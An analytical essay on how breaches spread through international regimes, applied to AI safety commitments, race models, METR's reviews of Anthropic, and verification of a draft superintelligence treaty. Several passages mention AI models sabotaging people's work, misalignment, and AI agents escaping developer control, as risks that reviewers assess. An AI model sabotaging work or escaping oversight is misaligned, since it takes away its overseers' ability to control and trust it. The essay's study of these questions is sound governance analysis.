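| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
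| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

Grades stayed level or rose slightly after Meta's refusal in July 2025, which suggests that the refusal did not set off a general decline. But all the grades were poor, and a developer could quietly weaken its safeguards without any change in its score, because the index measures what companies publish and promise as well as what they do. Even under the AI Act, the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, as campaigners quoted by Uuk complain.

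The most recent commitments are in a White House accord that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee these measures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

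The accord has no penalties, and it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Meta, which had rejected the European code, and xAI, which had rejected most of it, both signed the accord. Companies may sign more readily, and later show a better compliance record, because the accord demands less of them, as with undemanding treaties. An auditor's report could eventually serve as something like a formal finding on compliance, but a company that disliked the report might be able to hire a different auditor.

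### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have written conditional compliance into their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy at the time similarly allowed it to lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to cross a dangerous level of capability without adequate protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It also had to acknowledge that risk and press the American government to act.

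In Granovetter's riot model, such a clause can set a developer's threshold at one, meaning that a single careless competitor is enough to permit weaker safeguards, even if that competitor never signed anything. If several developers have such clauses, the same competitor triggers all of them at once. The clauses allow weaker safeguards but don't require them, so a spiral would still depend on companies wanting to weaken theirs.

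Focusing on added risk, usually called marginal risk, can also let the total risk grow. Suppose a careless developer creates a 5% chance of a serious attack in a given year, and ten others each decide that adding one percentage point would be small by comparison. All ten have followed their own policies, but the total risk has tripled to 15%. Each new contribution also looks smaller as the total rises.

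Mistakes could also start the process. A developer can rarely inspect a rival's safeguards, and rivals have commercial reasons to keep quiet about them. If ten developers each had a 5% chance in a year of wrongly concluding that a competitor lacked protection, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. If that developer then weakened its own safeguards, the others could cite a real example.

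There is still a serious argument for these clauses. A developer that promised to stop regardless of what others did might hand the lead to someone less careful, and such a promise has little value if nobody expects the developer to keep it. Publishing the condition can also deter rivals from carelessness, because they have less to gain from it if they know the developer will match it. Fear of a general breakdown sustains cooperation in some repeated games in the same way. This deterrent works only if rivals value the careful developer's restraint, which a company intent on overtaking that developer may not.

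The EU has tried to limit the use of such clauses. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories of its code that they should rely on them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A German trade article, *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), adds that pointing to a competitor would not be enough. It also raises the question of who decides whether a rival's model is less safe, and reports that the office had not yet presented a final method.

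Anthropic changed its approach more fundamentally in 2026, when version 3 of its policy separated what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and finds it unclear how far Anthropic would follow its proposed industry rules if others did not. His later post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, that the new version drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable.

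This change fits conditional compliance but is poor evidence of contagion. No rival's breach appears to have triggered it, and a developer could abandon an unconditional promise because keeping it had become too burdensome. Competition would make that more likely even if every other company had kept its word. Calvin also lists a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after the White House accord: "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will find it hard to keep any safeguard that would lose it the lead.

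### A model of the race

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modelled this pressure in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). In their model, two teams race to build a powerful AI system. In each round, each team either takes or skips safety precautions, which require money and time. A team that skips them moves faster by a factor *s* but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to imitate whoever does better, so skipping precautions can spread through a population of developers.

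The main results follow from a short calculation. If the prize is worth 100 per round at a careful team's pace, and we ignore the smaller costs and earnings along the way, two careful teams can expect 50 each. If *s* is 1.5, a careless team reaches the prize in two-thirds of the time, so it gains 1.5 times as much per round. Against a careful rival, it can expect 150 × (1 − *p*), and the rival gets nothing. Two careless teams can expect 75 × (1 − *p*) each.

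The last column below extends the example to many developers, each equally likely to race against any of the others.

| Risk of disaster | Both careful | Careless against a careful rival | Both careless | Share of careful rivals needed to make care worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | No share is enough |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | No share is enough |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 82% |
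| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 18% |

At a 20% risk, the teams do better as a group by rushing. At 50%, they would all be better off being careful, but each gains by skipping the precautions whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each team does best to be careful only if the other is careful too. Han and colleagues found that competition favours carelessness, although everyone would gain from safety, when the risk is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 33% to 78% here.

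The number of competitors also affects whether carelessness spreads. If four developers lead the field at a 70% risk and one becomes careless, each of the others has two careful rivals out of three (67%). That is below the 82% they need to keep their own precautions, so they give them up too. In a field of ten, one careless developer leaves each of the others with 89% careful rivals, so they keep their precautions. One refusal among a handful of AI companies could therefore do more damage than one refusal in a treaty with 190 members.

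*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han et al., 2022) models teams that choose whether to promise safety and are penalised only if they break the promise. This worked better than punishing all risky behaviour, which could also suppress fast work where the danger was low. In the example with a 50% risk, a team that breaks its promise to a careful rival earns 75 instead of 50, so any penalty above 25 removes the incentive. If the team expects its rival to cheat too, breaking the promise earns 37.5 and keeping it earns nothing, so the penalty must exceed 37.5.

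Today's AI commitments mostly lack that penalty. The model also probably understates the danger, because its disasters ruin only the careless team, while a catastrophe in the real race could harm everyone. That wider harm would make shared safety more valuable, but a company that ignored the harm to others would have no more reason to be careful than a team in the model does.

### How Anthropic answered METR

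METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and studies their risks, has come closest to making a finding on a leading developer's conduct. Anthropic invited METR to check several of the company's own assessments in 2026, so Anthropic's responses show how a developer treats a reviewer it has chosen.

The earliest exchange that year went smoothly. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR reviewed the version of 11 February and then a revised version received on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would have improved parts of it. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the content of the revised one. A developer that revises its report during a review is behaving like a regime member that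 accepts review, whether or not the reviewer prompted every change.

In the same months, METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had not removed information important to its conclusions. Meta's participation is another sign that its quarrel with Brussels had not turned it against outside review in general.

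METR was more critical in October. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities. In its review, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could accept the conclusion that the risk was low without having shown that its own method was sound.

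On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the company withheld the information because it was commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

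According to METR's statement in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, some of the missing passages contained findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risks. The same post quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had probably already crossed its own policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic accepted in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it disputed part of the reasoning, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

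None of this amounts to open rejection, but a company that controls what the public sees has less need for it. If the company removes the most damaging evidence, other developers cannot tell whether it has answered the criticism well, and they learn that a company can cooperate with a reviewer and still keep that evidence private. McCandlish's second reason is also hard to dismiss as a pretext, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could be dangerous. An independent body could test such a claim by reading the full text and publishing its own judgement of each redaction. METR had seen the sensitive material and could at least say that important parts were missing.

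Anthropic's good record may not predict how other developers would respond to reviewers, or how any developer would respond to harsher findings. The developers most willing to invite reviewers are probably also the most willing to listen to them, as with governments that agree to go to court. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it an unusual reason to look trustworthy. A company ordered to withdraw a profitable model would have much more to gain by refusing.

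### Closer to arms control, for some rules

Whether AI resembles arms control depends on what a rule requires. If only one company observes limits on how fast developers may advance, or on releasing models with dangerous abilities, it is at a disadvantage. Governments gave the same reason for hesitating over military AI, and the clauses about rivals' safeguards reflect the same concern. Compliance with these rules is therefore likely to depend on whether others comply, and a refusal by one of the few leaders could spread quickly.

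Other AI rules are more like human rights or ordinary consumer protection rules. A ban on sexual images made without consent protects the people in them, and one developer's breach does not endanger developers that comply. Labelling AI-generated content costs each company a little, but a rival that skips the labels gains no decisive advantage. Non-compliance with these rules would more plausibly spread through norm contagion, as companies repeat one another's complaints about over-regulation.

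Even the frontier rules offer a commercial benefit that arms control does not, because a developer that satisfies European regulators keeps its access to a large market. The limited response to Meta's refusal suggests that this benefit can keep companies committed when a rival stays out. It would be a weaker restraint on a government that believed AI would decide its next war, or on a company that believed the first to build a much more capable system would win everything.

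## Whether a regime's response can stop the spread

Members cannot react to a breach they have not heard about, so whoever detects one must decide whether to tell the others. Review bodies normally publish their findings, on the theory that exposure shames the violator and reassures everyone else. But governments with good intelligence services have sometimes hidden another country's breach to protect the rule it broke.

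### How exposure can cause more violations

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, describes two ways exposing a violation can lead to more. A member that learns how common violations are may conclude that others care little about the rule and would hardly blame it for breaking the rule too. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism, and it is a form of norm contagion. In the threat mechanism, a member learns that a neighbour or enemy has gained an advantage by breaking the rule, and breaks it too to defend itself.

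The game has three players: an enforcer with good intelligence, a suspect and an onlooker. Chance first determines whether the suspect would gain a lot or a little from breaking the rule, and the suspect then breaks it or complies. The enforcer sees what happened, but the onlooker does not. After a violation, chance determines whether the enforcer can punish severely or only mildly, and the enforcer either publishes its evidence or hides it. If it publishes, the suspect can return to compliance and escape punishment, or keep breaking the rule and be punished. Finally, the onlooker decides whether to break the rule.

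The enforcer wants as many states as possible to comply, and hiding evidence leaves it slightly worse off. Suppose each complying state is worth 5 to both the enforcer and the onlooker. The onlooker would gain 3 from having a nuclear weapon, plus another 4 in security if the suspect had one too. If the onlooker knows the suspect is complying, it gets 10 by complying and 8 by arming. If it knows the suspect has armed, it gets 5 by complying and 7 by arming, so it arms. If it hears nothing, it complies as long as it puts the chance of a secret weapon below 50%.

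With a cost of 1 for hiding evidence, the enforcer's results after a violation are:

| Situation | Publish | Hide | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure would make the suspect stop | 10 | 4 | Publish |
| The suspect would carry on, but the onlooker has little to fear and would comply anyway | 5 | 4 | Publish |
| The suspect would carry on, and the onlooker would arm if it knew | 0 | 4 | Hide |

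The enforcer therefore hides a violation only if exposing it would not reverse it and would lead another member to commit a violation, and if staying silent would keep that member compliant.

The mathematics supports only the threat mechanism. In the game, a member's own compliance is worth the same to it however many others comply, so in the example only the extra 4 in security can change the onlooker's mind. The evidence for the pessimism mechanism comes from studies of other settings, such as tax compliance, and from what American officials wrote about nuclear weapons.

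### What the United States hid

Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to examine how the United States handled 13 secret nuclear programmes from the late 1960s onwards. They recorded whether officials expected pressure to work and whether they feared that other countries would follow.

| | Low risk that others would follow | High risk that others would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Officials expected pressure to work | Algeria, Libya | Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan |
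| Officials expected pressure to fail | Argentina, Brazil | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

The United States hid only the five programmes in the bottom right-hand cell, as the theory predicts. Loyalty to allies does not explain this pattern well, because neither India nor Iraq was an ally.

By 1969, American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries outside the region would refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon.

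Brazil's programme seemed just as hard to stop, but the United States publicised it. Argentina was the only country likely to respond, and Brazil and Argentina did not regard each other as serious nuclear threats. American pressure angered both countries so much that they began to cooperate on nuclear matters. Brazil dismantled its programme in 1990.

A perfect score in 13 cases is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the category of publicity is broad enough to include private briefings to other governments. The same documents often record both the decision and the reasons for it, and an official who already wanted to stay silent had a reason to write that pressure was hopeless. The documents also record what officials feared, which may differ from what exposure would have caused.

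A leak provided a partial test in July 1970, when The New York Times reported that the American government assumed Israel had the bomb and that officials worried about the effect on India, Japan and Sweden. India tested a device four years later, though China's bomb had given India a stronger motive. Japan and Sweden stayed in the treaty. The test was partial because Israel never confirmed the report, so other governments could still treat it as a suspicion.

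### What concealment costs

Hiding violations makes silence less reassuring. In the example, suppose the onlooker thinks there is a 30% chance that the suspect has a weapon it will not give up. If the enforcer published everything it knew, silence would mean that the suspect was complying. If everyone knows that the enforcer hides such cases, the onlooker's estimate stays at 30% when it hears nothing, which is still low enough for it to comply. But if its estimate had started at 60%, it would arm whenever it heard nothing, including in the 40% of cases where the suspect had done nothing wrong.

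Carnegie and Carson concede that concealment can erode a regime in this way. An enforcer cannot credibly promise to publish everything, because it will want to make an exception each time it finds a breach it cannot reverse. They suggest that giving an international body more investigative power would help, since many states take part in its work and secrets are harder to keep there. Governments strengthened the IAEA after 1991, perhaps partly because the discovery of Iraq's programme had revealed how much the United States had withheld.

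Exposing a secret breach can turn it into an open rejection of the regime, because a government that might have dropped a secret programme without embarrassment must now publicly either back down or defy the regime. This is a reason to let members answer an accusation privately before the review body publishes a finding.

### Help and pressure: Russia and the ozone treaty

Once a violation is public, the other members can help the violator, punish it or make room for its objection. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals combines help with pressure. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) explains that another member, the treaty's secretariat or the country in difficulty can bring a case to a committee of ten members, which looks for an amicable solution. The full meeting of members can then offer money and technical help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's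 rights under the treaty.

In May 1995, Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned that they might not meet their obligations. In all five, the cause was the upheaval that followed the end of communism. Russia said it could not stop producing and using certain chemicals by the 1 January 1996 deadline. It never rejected the treaty's aims, but it argued that it was now poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help. It also owed the treaty's fund more than $54 million.

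The members acted before the deadline passed. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, from December 1995, allowed Russia to export the chemicals only to certain other former Soviet republics and required it to prevent their resale to other members. It also recommended international aid, which donors would hold back if questions about Russia's reports remained unsettled. According to Werksman, the meeting adopted the decision over Russia's objection.

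The UNEP Ozone Secretariat recorded a 41% fall in Russia's use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, weighted by the damage each chemical does. A project with grants of up to $60 million helped Russian companies switch to substitutes, according to the World Bank. Foreign donors also paid to close the factories, which had about half the world's capacity to make CFCs and related chemicals called halons, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

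The procedure was only partly responsible for the fall in Russian production. According to the World Bank, the country's output of ozone-depleting substances fell from a peak of 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998. Output of the main CFCs was already down to 16,770 weighted tonnes in 1996. The two series are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the fall came with the collapse of Soviet industry, before any aid could have had much effect.

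The export limits were the part of the response aimed most directly at other members. Russia was the main supplier to at least 20 countries in the region, so its surplus chemicals could have helped them break the rules too. It is harder to tell whether leniency towards Russia tempted other members to break the rules. The countries that joined its warning also had economic troubles, and most rich members were already ending production and selling substitutes.

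Paying a violator can also encourage other members to plead hardship. Suppose each of ten members must spend 10 to comply, and only two cannot afford it. If the regime pays 6 to any member that reports difficulty, the other eight have a reason to report it too, and the bill rises from 12 to 60. The aid to Russia came with export limits, annual reports and outside checks, which made it less attractive to a country that could have complied without help. Aid suits governments that cannot comply, but a powerful government that rejects a finding on principle has no use for it.

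### Threatened penalties: South Korea

In 1975, American officials concluded that South Korea was working towards a nuclear weapon. They feared a response from North Korea and Japan but thought pressure would succeed, because South Korea relied on the United States for trade, loans and defence. According to Carnegie and Carson, Washington threatened to withhold loans for nuclear power plants, $225 million a year in military aid and its promise of protection. It also spoke quietly to countries that might sell South Korea nuclear technology and leaked information to the press, while avoiding open criticism of its ally.

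South Korea suspended talks on buying a plant to extract plutonium in January 1976 and suspended its whole weapons programme that December. No country is known to have started a programme in response to South Korea's. Japan's reliance on American protection is enough to explain its restraint. North Korea, which did not depend on the United States, later built a bomb despite South Korea's suspension.

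The case shows how well a threat can work when the violator depends on the country making it and can back down without a public defeat. It is weaker evidence about open rejection, since no review body had made a finding and South Korea had not publicly refused anything. The penalty also came from one powerful ally, and in most regimes not every member has such an ally.

Penalties that fail to change a violator's behavior can still influence other governments. The United States kept sanctions on some countries partly to deter future violators, even though it had little hope of changing the sanctioned countries' policies. Such deterrence should work best on governments that would suffer as much from the same sanctions.

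### The right to object to whaling rules

The 1946 whaling convention lets members lawfully refuse a new rule. A rule on catches takes effect 90 days after the International Whaling Commission notifies its members, unless one of them objects. An objection delays the rule for everyone by at least another 90 days, during which other members can object too. The rule then binds every member that hasn't objected.

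This procedure suits members that comply only if their competitors do, since no country has to accept a limit before it knows who else will. During the extra time, one refusal could also set off others, as in Granovetter's model of riots.

Only four members filed objections to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling: Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru withdrew its objection the following year, and Japan later withdrew its objection under American pressure. Norway still maintains its objection and resumed commercial whaling under it in 1993. Russia kept the Soviet objection but has not used it to hunt commercially.

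The right to object therefore did not cause a general collapse, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because most members had no whaling industry and would have gained nothing by objecting. Iceland is more informative. Its parliament decided by a single vote not to object, which the country later regretted. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Norway's example may have influenced these decisions, but Iceland also had its own whalers who wanted to hunt.

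Norway has stayed in the commission and openly exceeds a limit that does not bind it, while Japan turned to research whaling and eventually left. Two cases cannot establish a general pattern, and Japan faced different pressures, but the contrast suggests that removing a lawful way to opt out can change how a country defies a limit without ending the defiance. If the opt-out remains, however, the limit does not bind one of the few countries that want to exceed it. That may be tolerable for whaling, but an agreement to limit dangerous AI could fail if even one leading developer opted out.

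### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer the most detailed proposal for handling violations of an AI agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. No government has adopted their draft. It would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, less than some early 2025 models used, and would restrict research that could make training cheaper. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

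The draft sets short deadlines because a developer could make dangerous progress while diplomats talked:

| Step | Who decides or acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge another member's concern | The accused member | 36 hours |
| Explain its conduct | The accused member | 5 days |
| Order an inspection of a suspected site | The council, by consensus | None stated |
| Let the inspectors in | The country where the site is | 24 hours |
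| Take "protective action" | Any member | None |
| Review the protective action | The council, afterwards | None stated |

If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, demand that the member give up computer chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. Protective action can mean sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. It must be necessary and proportionate, and members should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time is short. A member that takes protective action must publicly explain the action's purpose and the conditions for ending it. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements.

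A member can act without the council's approval if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to. Scher and colleagues hope that the deadlines are short enough for members to wait for a ruling first. In the early steps, the accusing member notifies the accused and the treaty's officials, so the accused can correct a mistake before the dispute becomes public.

The draft also includes terms meant to prevent exits from spreading, on the grounds that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow. A departing member must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips before it leaves, and remain subject to protective action afterwards. Few governments would leave on those terms. As with Japan's whaling, some might instead stay and either cheat or openly refuse inspections.

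### Ambiguous signs of a violation

Whether a response can stop the spread depends heavily on how reliable the evidence of non-compliance is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check how countries use AI chips: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as electricity use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

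Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agreement has 50 members, two of which are cheating, and that each method has a 50% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of flagging an innocent country.

| Rule for making an accusation | Cheats accused | Innocent members accused | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one method raises an alarm | 2.0 of 2 | 12.7 of 48 | 13% |
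| At least two methods raise an alarm | 1.8 of 2 | 1.6 of 48 | 53% |

Waiting for a second alarm removes most of the false accusations and few of the correct ones. But almost half of the remaining accusations are wrong, which is far too many to justify a military strike. The methods may also fail at the same time, for example if one government defeats the sensors and deceives the staff.

Baker and colleagues suggest five increasingly serious responses to unclear evidence. The inspecting side can ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, or use methods that would normally be too intrusive, such as reading a developer's code. In an extreme case it could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. It could also impose part of a penalty, so that a country could not hide one large violation among several doubtful ones.

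A pause is expensive, but a country that turns out to be innocent can switch its chips back on. A pause only stops violations on chips that the inspectors know about, so a government with a secret data centre could agree to pause its other chips and continue the violations there.

A government suspected of a breach might also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a breach in itself and as a sign of a more serious one, as nuclear inspectors do. This would discourage refusals, but it would also count against a government that sincerely feared inspectors would steal its military or commercial secrets.

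Many of the technical verification methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the great majority of the approaches they examined still needed years of research. Inspectors could fill some of the gaps sooner if governments gave them physical access to data centres.

### Fast detection and the violator's lead

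Quick detection can discourage a violation even without a penalty, because it leaves the violator little time to get ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models two rival blocs that have agreed to limit AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning a race for AI dominance is worth 1.5, and losing the race is worth 0. A race also has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves both blocs with 0.

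If the first bloc to defect has a probability *w* of winning, its expected value from defecting is 1.5 × 0.9 × *w*, or 1.35*w*. It therefore gains by defecting only if *w* is above about 74%. If the other bloc notices at once and the race starts level, *w* is about 50% and defection is worth 0.68. If the defector can work undetected until its chance of winning reaches 85%, defection is worth 1.15 and the agreement fails.

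The result is sensitive to the assumed values. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, leaving little room for slow detection. The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than human extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing is worth 0.3, the limit falls from 74% to about 68%.

In the model, the second bloc responds to a detected violation by abandoning the agreement. Fast detection therefore deters the first breach through the threat of total collapse, as in the repeated games that Wolitzky describes. If a breach occurs anyway, fast detection does nothing to contain it, and a convincing false alarm would also end the agreement. If each bloc had a 3% chance a year of setting off such an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 46%.

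Aarne and Petrie also warn that an agreement based only on inspection could collapse suddenly, because both blocs would still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips that they could immediately use for the dangerous work the agreement had prevented. Rules built into the chips would slow this down. But if one bloc secretly found a way around those rules, its rival would still be bound by them and could fall far behind. They conclude that an agreement based on inspection would probably be more stable, provided the inspections work.

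### Whether protective action contains a spiral

Protective action could stop non-compliance from spreading if it removed the violator's advantage before other members felt they had to match it. A member that trusted its partners to shut down a secret project would have less reason to start its own. For this to work, the evidence of a violation must be good, the action must succeed, and other governments must believe that the action will end when the threat does.

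Two precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are discouraging. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it had obstructed weapons inspectors, who left before the bombing and did not return until November 2002. After the June 2025 attack on its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Force may have delayed the Iranian programme, but it deprived the oversight regime of much of its information about what remained. Other members of an AI agreement would need that kind of information to feel safe while complying.

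The power to strike could also start a spiral of concealment and suspicion. A country that fears an attack on its data centres has reason to move them underground or hide where its chips are, even if it has broken no rules. Its rivals could reasonably read this as preparation for a violation. The promise not to retaliate offers little protection, because the target can argue that the promise does not cover a strike that was unnecessary or disproportionate.

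Governments often have more time than the draft's emergency clause implies. The accused member's five days and the 24 hours for site access add up to six days, plus the council's time to decide. If a banned training run takes three months, six days is only about 7% of the time the violator needs. Waiting would be riskier if a developer had stolen a finished model or discovered a much cheaper training method. Aarne and Petrie thought in 2025 that an AI developer was unlikely to be able to gain a decisive advantage within hours.

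Pausing the suspect's chips during those six days would probably be the best first response, because it would remove most of the violator's gain and limit the damage from a mistake. An independent panel, like one designed to separate sincere objectors from evaders, could review the evidence while the chips were off. Military action would remain an option against a country that refused to pause or was running a secret site.

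### When the violator is a lead state

These procedures are weakest against the United States and China. Because the draft's council needs consensus to order an inspection, either country could block any inspection on its own territory, including of its data centres. The ozone treaty's members, by contrast, were able to limit Russia's exports even though Russia objected.

Detection would probably be less of a problem, because the draft lets the two countries run their own intelligence operations and gives both everything the treaty's technical body learns. But neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, and sanctions would hurt both economies. The smaller members would also depend on two governments that might hide a violation, as the United States did with Israel's, if they thought publicity would lead to more violations.

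The United States and China would affect the speed of a race more than the other members would. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. If one of the two defected, the most dangerous response would therefore come from the other. When Washington blocked appeals at the WTO, some members built a substitute. The remaining members of a pause agreement could not easily carry on in the same way without the United States and China, because their agreement would leave out the leading developers.

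Scher and colleagues mention other safeguards that their draft leaves out. Each country could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or the countries could place important data centres in third countries. New chips could also require regular permission from several governments to keep running. Permanent switches would be dangerous in a crisis, since a government that feared losing its chips might disable its rival's first. Expiring permissions are safer because a government that withheld one by mistake could restore it. But any government whose approval was required could threaten to withhold it to put pressure on the others, so both lead states would have to accept a veto over their AI industries before either had broken a rule.
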